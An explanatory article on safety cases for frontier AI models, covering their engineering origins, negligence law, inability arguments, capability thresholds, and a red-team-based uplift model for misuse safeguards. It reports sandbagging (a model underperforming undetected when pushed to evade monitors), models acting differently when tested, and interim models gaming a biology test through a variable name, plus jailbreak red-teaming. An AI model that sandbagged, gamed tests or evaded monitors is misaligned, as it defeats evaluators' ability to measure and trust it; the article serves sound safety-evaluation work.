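# Safety Cases for Deploying Frontier AI Models and Their Role as a Standard of Care

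## What is a safety case, and what is a standard of care?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for reactors, oil platforms and aircraft for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply the method to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The safety case usually informs a decision about whether to release such a model, and the fear is that somebody will use the model to help cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack.

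A standard of care is the level of caution that the law expects of a person or company. Courts apply it after someone has been harmed.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", ideally as a number. The arguments are the reasons for thinking that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports those arguments, and can include test results, calculations, records and expert judgement. The scope specifies which version of the system the case covers, who may use it, for how long, and with which protections running. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the author persuades them otherwise. A safety case therefore needs more than test results or a list of the good practices a company followed, because neither explains why the system is safe enough.

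For example, an engineer on an oil platform might have to show that a pump can run without bursting the pipe it feeds. The scope of her safety case is this pump, this liquid and the next two years, with a relief valve in place that opens automatically when the pressure gets too high. Her objective is that the pipe will not burst, and she splits it into three smaller claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
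|---|---|---|
| The pipe holds at any pressure up to 100 bar | The weakest joint sets the limit, and the test covered every joint | Certificate of a pressure test at 150 bar |
| The pressure never passes 90 bar | Only a blocked outlet could push it higher, and in that event the valve opens and carries off the pump's whole flow | Bench test of the valve; flow calculation |
| Nobody runs the pump without the valve | A fitter needs a signed permit to remove the valve, and the permit takes the pump out of service | Permit records; last year's audit |

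The argument, in the middle column, is the easiest part to neglect. Suppose that a fire under the pipe could also raise the pressure. The second claim would then fail even though every certificate in the right-hand column was genuine, because the argument leaves out fire. Engineers often draw this structure as a flow chart, using goal structuring notation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) uses the same notation for AI, and lets whoever writes the case attach a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk.

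Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a language model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope includes a margin for improvements users might achieve over a year through better prompting and added tools. If the improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new case. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside testers who try to make the model misbehave, and a consultation with experts on which abilities would be dangerous. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

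Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described their 2024 attempts at safety cases as sketches and thought a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case.

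### From reactors to language models

The safety case first took formal shape in the British nuclear industry in 1965, when the Nuclear Installations Act made a licence compulsory for nuclear plants. A standard condition of the licence obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). Large chemical sites came under a similar duty in 1984, after an explosion at Flixborough in England and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy. Offshore oil followed only after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, the public inquiry traced the trigger to a change of shifts, when the incoming crew did not know that the outgoing crew had taken the safety valve off a condensate pump. The permit system, which supports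 the third claim in the table, had failed. The energy secretary told Parliament that senior managers had been too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained (Hansard, 1990). The inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992, and after November 1995 it was unlawful to run a platform in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

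Safety cases spread to AI in less than a year. Clymer and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024, and Buhl and colleagues published theirs that October. The AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research programme that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added the idea to their safety policies. This history comes largely from *Clear, Compelling Arguments* by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who complain that the AI version leaves out much of what safety engineers mean by the term.

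### Who has to show that the system is safe

Safety rules can be prescriptive or goal-setting. Wilkinson, who was an offshore safety official in Australia, gives a British example of each. A prescriptive regulation from 1965 prohibited using a power press after anyone had set its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 set a goal, that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the owner to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them. A safety case regime is also goal-setting, but it requires the operator to persuade a regulator, in writing, that the goal has been met.

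In Britain, the goal is to reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable. Operators can take cost into account but must spend more where the danger is greater. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for nuclear inspectors, leaves the format to the operator but requires a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

The operator has to write the safety case mainly because it knows the plant. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from writing the case, before any regulator reads it. He describes an operator that noticed, while preparing its case, that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. But he denies that this is self-regulation, and says it works only under a competent, independent regulator with the power to stop the activity.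 Once the regulator has accepted the case, the operator's description of how it runs the plant "becomes the law", so running it any other way is an offence.

Safety cases have spread widely, but how well they work is hard to establish. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the cost to industry at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995 and found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. However, the regulator drew that evidence from risk figures in a limited number of the safety cases themselves, rather than from accident counts. When outside researchers asked 21 companies what had changed their safety management, nine at least partly credited the regulations, and most of the others named the Piper Alpha inquiry instead. Buhl and colleagues accept that little empirical evidence shows safety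 cases work, but note that practitioners mostly believe they do.

They still favour safety cases for frontier AI. Fixed rules are easier for outsiders to check and give a company more legal certainty, but hardly anybody knows what the right rules for AI are. The technology changes quickly, most of the expertise sits inside a handful of companies, and those companies can afford the paperwork. The drawback is that safety cases depend heavily on the reviewer's judgement. For now, the AI Security Institute's researchers expect safety cases to be most useful for decisions inside companies, where the developer's own staff may write the case, review it and decide on it. By Wilkinson's criteria, this arrangement lacks the independent scrutiny that the rest of the process depends on.

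### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

AI companies publish many safety documents, but few are called safety cases. The most common is the safety framework, a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them. At the core of most is an if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. For instance, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then the developer must make sure consumers cannot easily get that help from it. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold. A company can have more than one framework. In May 2026 OpenAI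 (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

Unlike a framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models, a system card covers only one. Developers publish the card with a new model to report the tests they ran and the results. Buhl and colleagues observe that system cards arguably contain a safety argument already. If the card shows that the model did badly on tests of weapons knowledge, the reader is meant to conclude that the model cannot do much damage, even if the developer never writes out the reasoning. This is an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe to release because it lacks the ability to contribute seriously to a catastrophe.

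A risk report is a developer's assessment of how much danger its models pose at a given date with their safeguards in place. It may cover several models, and it tends to come closest to a safety case. If the developer commits to an acceptable level of risk and argues that a particular model stays below it in a particular kind of use, the report is a safety case even if it isn't called one.

In a safety case, unlike in a framework or a system card, the developer has to argue that doing what it promised makes the model safe enough. On the oil platform, a framework would be the owner's rule that every high-pressure pump needs a tested relief valve, and a system card would be the folder of test results for this pump. An inspector could read both and still not know why a tested valve is sufficient. Similarly, a developer that has kept to its framework must still justify the framework itself, for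 example by explaining why its capability thresholds sit where they do and why a model just below them is fit for release.

### Negligence and the standard of care

Negligence law lets people recover compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. In the United States it is mostly judge-made, and its details differ from state to state. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that the injured person must prove duty, breach, causation and damage on the balance of probabilities.

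Suppose the pipe in the pump example bursts and burns a visitor to the platform. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the owner owed her a duty of care. Modern courts usually accept this readily, because they recognise a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for others. She must also show a breach, which means that the owner took less care than the law expects, perhaps by starting the pump without checking for the valve. To establish causation, she must show that the pipe would not have burst but for the owner's carelessness, and that the injury was not so remote or unforeseeable that it would be unfair to hold the owner responsible. Finally, she must have suffered actual damage. An owner who runs the pump without a valve for a year and causes no damage may have broken a regulation but is not liable in negligence.

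Several of these are harder to prove with a frontier model. The person who does the harm is often a criminal who used the model, and courts hesitate to hold one party responsible for another's wrongdoing unless the first party actively increased the danger. A developer can also argue that a malicious user broke the chain of causation. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated such users as foreseeable, and he thinks the developer's position is stronger when an outsider has retrained the model and its behaviour has changed substantially. He is less sympathetic to the defence that the model itself acted unpredictably, since the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls. Bodily injury and broken property qualify as damage, but courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss.

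The standard of care is the test for breach. It is ordinarily reasonable care, meaning what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the defendant's place, as decided by a jury. The test is objective, so a teenager with a new licence must drive as carefully as anyone else. It is also based on what people should do, which may be more than they usually do. A developer that took the same precautions as its competitors has evidence in its favour, but it can still lose if the whole industry was careless. Choi suspects that customary care, the looser test by which courts judge doctors, might suit AI better while experts still disagree about good practice.

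A safety case and a negligence suit can concern the same release. The safety case addresses beforehand whether the system's risk is low enough, and the suit addresses afterward whether the developer was careful. A developer may be careful and still release a system that turns out to be dangerous, or be careless and avoid harm by luck. Even so, the safety case is likely to be the fullest record of what the developer knew, what it assumed and which protections it relied on. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases in hindsight to decide whether a developer was negligent. An injured person's lawyer might look in the safety case for a safeguard that the developer described but failed to run, while the developer's lawyer might offer the same document as proof of care. The law requires an oil platform's operator to follow the safety case that the regulator accepted. An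 AI developer that approved its own safety case has no such acceptance to point to, and it is an open question whether others will use that document as the standard for judging the release.

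## How does a developer argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe?

The simplest safety case is an inability argument, which has to hold even with every safeguard switched off. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets one out step by step for cyberattacks.

One safety case template starts from the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to claims that a test score can support. At some steps, the developer splits a claim into narrower ones that together cover it. At others, the developer replaces a claim that nobody can check directly with one that can be tested. For example, "the model cannot help an amateur break into a power grid" becomes "the model fails these break-in exercises". The argument assumes that the narrower claims leave nothing out and that the exercises resemble real attacks.

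### Naming the harm and its pathways

The developer first states the harm and how much risk of it is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues describe the acceptable level in words because they think a number would suggest more rigour than the field has. They also assume that someone else has already set this level and weighed the model's benefits.

Next the developer lists the pathways to the harm. Each pathway combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model is dangerous on this pathway if it raises that person's skill to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or higher. The developer concentrates on the pathways that require the least skill, reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

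This step fails if the list leaves out an important pathway. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues recommend involving national cybersecurity authorities. Starting with the easiest pathways also assumes that the pathways easiest for people are also easiest for models, which may not be true. The worked example measures only skill, so a model that didn't make an expert more skilled but let her run a hundred attacks at once would pass. Goemans and colleagues leave this problem for further research.

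Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, so the developer instead promises to watch for new attacks, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This plan does not show that the model lacks any ability. It fails if the damage happens faster than the developer can respond, or if the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable product. A developer that has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, cannot withdraw the model at all, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

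### Choosing tasks that stand in for the pathway

No one can test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so the developer picks substitute tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer then sets a pass mark that corresponds to an apprentice's ability, ideally by having non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only a search engine.

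The inference that the model cannot give the attacker serious help has two premises. The first is that a model able to give such help would score above the mark, and the second is that this model scored below it. The test supports only the second premise. The first holds only if the tasks are no harder than the real pathway, because a model can fail harder tasks and still know enough to be dangerous. Easy tasks therefore make the strongest inability arguments, but improving models pass them first.

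A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to pick tasks that its model does badly on. Scores for separate skills may also miss what the model can do when it combines them. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

### Getting the model's best performance

A low score is weak evidence of inability if the testers did not elicit the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues want testers to try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of success until more effort brings little improvement. Testers should also let the model work as an agent, taking many steps by itself, because an attacker with some technical skill could do the same. OpenAI runs some of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. This helps testers avoid mistaking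 a refusal for an inability.

Even so, somebody may later get more out of the model than the testers did. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound on what a model can do. A national intelligence service might train a copy of the model on a private collection of software flaws that no tester has seen. Goemans and colleagues propose setting the score at which a model counts as dangerous low enough to leave a margin for such improvements.

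A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, the company's flagship model, could strategically underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. This does not show that Astra held back in its capability tests, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. But a developer who uses a low score from such a model to argue that it lacks a capability now has to explain why the score reflects what the model can do.

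### A laboratory trial with novices

Automated tests don't include the person the model is supposed to help. Goemans and colleagues concede that inability arguments are less credible without reliable experiments on human users. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind in a biology laboratory.

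In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had minimal laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request.

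The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were much less useful for assembling DNA, because they frequently supplied the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

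So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a modest hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling. The group with models also tended to get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the trial tracked.

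Frontier models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests, and a developer can cite the trial as evidence that such scores overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, even for models of that period. More practised users might have gained more, since participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

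The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. If a strong model fails a test, a weaker one would presumably fail too, but a weak model's failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks of the trial, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, tested Astra and recorded its highest score yet on a set of difficult virology questions. According to the Astra system card, Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate designable proteins within the limits of its task. Wrong DNA sequences held back the novices in 2025, and a model that made fewer such mistakes might have changed the result. This problem is hard to fix because even a prompt trial describes models that developers have already replaced. Hong and colleagues finished collecting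 data in August 2025 and published in February 2026.

### Which models have crossed the thresholds

As long as a developer can argue that a model is below a capability threshold, it can release the model without the safeguards that the threshold requires. OpenAI has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, while the Critical level concerns an expert trying to make a novel pathogen. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

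| Date | Model | Domain | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | High, as a precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Chemical and biological weapons | Reached Anthropic's threshold for known weapons but not for novel ones |
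| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Cybersecurity | Critical |

The early entries show OpenAI giving up the inability argument before it had proof of danger. ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, produced mixed results in biology. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it outscored at least four-fifths of PhD experts but did not beat their consensus answers. Specialists who tried it thought its mistakes could still set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice, but rated it High because earlier models had been close to the threshold and a series of small improvements could together carry a model over it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections.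 OpenAI gave the same explanation for its rating of GPT-5.

The rating is consistent with the burden of proof in a safety case, which lies with the developer. The laboratory trial gives some reason to suspect that the precaution is unnecessary for the 2025 models, but the trial could not have ruled out meaningful help from them.

OpenAI took the same approach to Astra's cyber abilities. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it slowed development until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September it had firmer evidence, and it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

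By then, the capture-the-flag exercises in Goemans and colleagues' template were of little use for showing that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had retired its own set because most scores were near the maximum. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, although OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered some of the flaws from its training data. The company therefore had experts test Astra on a widely used browser, giving it the source code and some standard tools but no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and used them to run its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then noticed that the version they had given Astra lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

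An outside testing firm, Irregular, got less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-to-fake challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, one could dispute whether Astra met it. Arguing that the model was incapable of serious harm would be much harder, and OpenAI instead defended the release by pointing to its safeguards.

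OpenAI made another Critical determination on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the company was releasing GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and had rated the previous version High. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Customers buy this model to find and exploit flaws, so an inability argument about cyberattacks would contradict the product's purpose.

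### The remaining argument about novel weapons

In biology, developers can still try to argue that their models fall short of the higher thresholds. In its finding on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic draws the line between known and novel weapons, much as OpenAI does with its two levels. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra includes four tests that serve as proxies for the skills an expert might need to design a new pathogen.

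| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells would package successfully | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations would change the activity of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which mammals' cell receptors would let three bat coronaviruses in | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations would appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolved | 12.58 | 9.40 (lower is better) |

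Astra missed all four thresholds. The last three tests use unpublished laboratory results, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. OpenAI also argues that the protein task is narrower than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it may have limited ability to do the broader task. This is the right kind of reason, because a substitute task should be no harder than the pathway it represents.

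The thresholds themselves are less secure. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and for the last three tests it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change the method and cover more pathways. Two older tests, which it retired with Astra's release, show how test results can mislead. In one, the model had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, without being told how many of the five candidates were correct. Some interim versions of the model inferred from a variable name in the test software that only one was correct. In the other, the score depended on another AI model's predictions about DNA, so a model could score well by copying the other model's errors.

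OpenAI says it has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists on the likely bottlenecks and the safeguards such a model would need. The likely bottlenecks include designing the pathogen and getting help with the laboratory work.

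## How does a developer argue that safeguards keep a capable model from being misused?

Once tests show that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the developer needs a safeguard argument, the claim that protections around the model keep the risk of misuse below a stated level. The argument does not have to show that the protections are unbreakable, and it probably could not, because people get around them with jailbreaks, inputs that lead a model to give answers it should refuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, warns that training may never make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It compares them to inputs that fool image-recognition systems, a problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers.

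The argument depends on how much effort the safeguards add to misuse. If dangerous help takes months of extra effort to extract, most people who want it will give up or run out of time, and the developer can try to show that the remaining risk is small enough.

The fullest public example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author also led the 2024 proposal to write safety cases for AI, and several co-authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper describes a hypothetical developer that offers an AI assistant over the internet. The developer knows from its own tests that, without safeguards, the assistant could meaningfully help a novice do large-scale harm. The paper doesn't specify the harm, although parts of its evidence refer to pathogens.

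### The claims

The developer first expresses its risk limit as a number, such as expected deaths per year. Goemans and colleagues avoided numbers in their template, but Clymer and colleagues need a number because their argument ends in a calculation. The developer in their example wants the assistant with safeguards to be about as risky as a less capable model without them.

| | Claim | Evidence |
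|---|---|---|
| C0 | With its safeguards, the assistant does not raise the risk of a class of harm above the limit | Follows from C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | The assistant could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices along one particular pathway | Experts' reading of the capability tests |
| C2 | While the safeguards run and the developer follows its response policies, the risk on that pathway stays below the limit | Attempts to get past the safeguards, a mathematical model of risk, and a promise to correct problems within a month |
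| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

C1 is an inability argument about every pathway except one, so it has the usual weaknesses of such arguments. It also limits the case to novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as having little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A developer whose model could also help trained biologists would need a second case for them, with different tests.

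There is little evidence for C3, and it would not cover a developer that loosened its own safeguards because paying customers complained about refusals. Shah and colleagues consider protection against theft necessary, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or account checks. If another business runs the model, it may control some of the safeguards, so the developer cannot keep the promise alone.

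Most of the work goes into C2. The developer has to show that its tests are conservative, meaning that any errors overstate the danger. It also has to show that its risk estimate will hold for at least the next month, and that a month is long enough to deal with any problems.

### The safeguards

The imagined developer trains the assistant to refuse requests that would help with the harm. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that this late stage of training changes a model only superficially, so refusal training alone is a weak barrier. The developer adds two classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content. One checks each request before it reaches the assistant, and the other checks the request and the answer together. Both block and record what they catch.

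Users also have to prove who they are, so anyone the developer bans will struggle to open a new account. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, an employee reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.

To keep the protections up to date, the developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

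Clymer and colleagues chose these safeguards because they expected companies to use them and thought they would be somewhat effective. They do not claim to have found the best combination. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not recommend a combination because researchers are still working out how to measure how well each safeguard resists attack.

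### Paying people to get past them

The developer hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort this takes. Experts on the harm write a set of dangerous requests that covers each stage of the pathway, in roughly the proportions that a real attacker would need. The employees who build the safeguards never see the set, so they cannot tune the safeguards to it. Some requests may be too dangerous to show even to the red team. The developer can replace these with safer ones but must justify the substitution, for instance by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on both kinds.

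Red-team members can word their requests as they like and tackle them in any order. A grader compares each answer with the one the unprotected assistant would have given, and scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (just as helpful). For each member, the developer then plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. A curve that climbs slowly means each new answer takes a lot of effort. A sudden steep rise suggests the member has found a universal jailbreak, a simple method that works on any request. The developer combines the members' curves and extends the result to estimate how long an attacker would need to get any given number of answers.

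This estimate is conservative only if the red team is better than the attackers at getting past the safeguards. The developer hires contractors with a record of doing so, pays them a bonus for results, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the release to go ahead. Members of the public can also take part, and earn money only when they succeed. Everyone gets at least as much information and access as a novice would have. Shah and colleagues would also give the red team full knowledge of the protections, or loosen the protections during the test, because a real attacker might put in far more effort than any paid tester.

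If the developer kept banning red-team members, they would spend time creating new accounts and find fewer jailbreaks. Instead, the developer lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their total time. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

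The daily retraining causes a similar problem. A member who found a working jailbreak could use it on every request before the next update. A real attacker would benefit less, according to the experts in the example, because a novice has no use for more than three answers a day. So in the test, the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests as well as every 24 hours. The experts' assumption may be reasonable for laboratory work, where a person has to grow something between questions, but it is harder to believe of someone writing malicious software.

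The developer also has to argue that the assistant behaves the same way in the test as it does with real users. A model could refuse dangerous requests when it recognised a test and answer them later. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons for discounting this possibility. A model with goals of its own would be unlikely to want to help novices build weapons, and models did not seem able to hide this behaviour throughout safety testing. The first reason still looks sound, but the second needs new support because Astra was able to underperform undetected when testers pushed it to.

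### From lost time to risk

The red team's results are measured in hours, but the limit is in deaths or some other measure of harm. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with what they call an uplift model. For any given situation, they calculate the yearly risk as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from each success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers invest, from those who give up early to those who persist for months, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. Experts estimate most of these quantities, partly from the results of capability tests.

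The developer calculates R without the assistant, using the success curve p(none), and again for the protected assistant, using the curve p(post). The uplift is the difference:

Uplift = R(post) − R(none)

Clymer and colleagues define R(none) as the risk when nobody has the assistant, but their printed formula for it uses p(pre), the curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a slip for p(none), which they define as the chance of success when nobody has the assistant.

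In the model, safeguards have a single effect, which is to make everything take longer. Suppose that an attacker can use Q answers a month. With an unprotected assistant, making use of r answers takes r/Q months. With safeguards, it takes the same r/Q months plus E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards r times, which comes from the red team's curves. By the end the attacker has received the same help and has the same chance of success:

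p(post) at time r/Q + E(r) = p(pre) at time r/Q

For example, an attacker who can use three answers a day will use 90 in a month. If the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards 90 times takes two months, the attacker needs three months to make the progress that would have taken one month without safeguards.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose novices make ten attempts a year and each success would kill 1,000 people, so aD is 10,000 deaths a year. Most attackers give up after a month, but a tenth keep going for a year. The safeguards triple the time everything takes.

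| Time invested | Share of attackers | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| **Expected deaths per year** | | **13** | **92** | **19** |

Without the assistant, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01), or 13 a year. The unprotected assistant raises it to 92, an uplift of 79.

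The last column comes from dividing each attacker's time by three. Three months with the protected assistant are equivalent to one month with the unprotected one, so the chance of success is 0.002. Twelve months are equivalent to four, for which the assumed chance is 0.013. One month is equivalent to ten days, which is too short to achieve anything. Expected deaths come to 19, an uplift of 6.

If the limit is an uplift of 10 deaths a year, the developer can release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one. The case holds only while the safeguards keep working, and it depends on how accurately the red team measured the delay. If the safeguards only doubled the time, expected deaths would be about 34 and the uplift about 21, about twice the limit, assuming the chances of success follow straight lines between the known points.

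In the example, safeguards stop the people who give up after a month, but the most persistent tenth of attackers account for 13 of the remaining 19 deaths. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people would spend a year on such a project, and experts have few cases from which to estimate that number.

At the other extreme, very strong safeguards can make the formula misleading. If they multiplied the time by ten, expected deaths would appear to fall from 13 a year with no assistant to about three with the protected assistant. But an attacker slowed that much would presumably go back to books and search engines. A developer should therefore count the uplift as zero rather than count the difference as lives saved.

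### What the calculation assumes

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model:

1. Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of effort.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers ask the protected assistant for the same things, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one.
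6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from having more.

They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but believe a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing cautious values. For the sixth, the developer can set the number of daily answers to the most an attacker could use at any stage.

The second is harder to fix this way. News of a powerful assistant may tempt more people to try, but the formula uses the same number of attempts with and without the release. Suppose the release in the worked example raises attempts by half. Expected deaths with the protected assistant rise from 19 to 28.5, while the figure without the assistant stays at 13, so the uplift is 15.5 and the case fails. A cautious developer who assumed 50% more attempts in both scenarios would get an uplift of only 9 and would pass. The developer therefore has to estimate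 the number of attempts with the release and without it separately.

The fourth assumption excludes the possibility that an assistant makes attacks more harmful as well as quicker. If it helped a novice choose a deadlier pathogen, D would rise too. The fifth may understate what a sensible attacker can do, since using the assistant only when nothing else would help might reduce the time lost to the safeguards.

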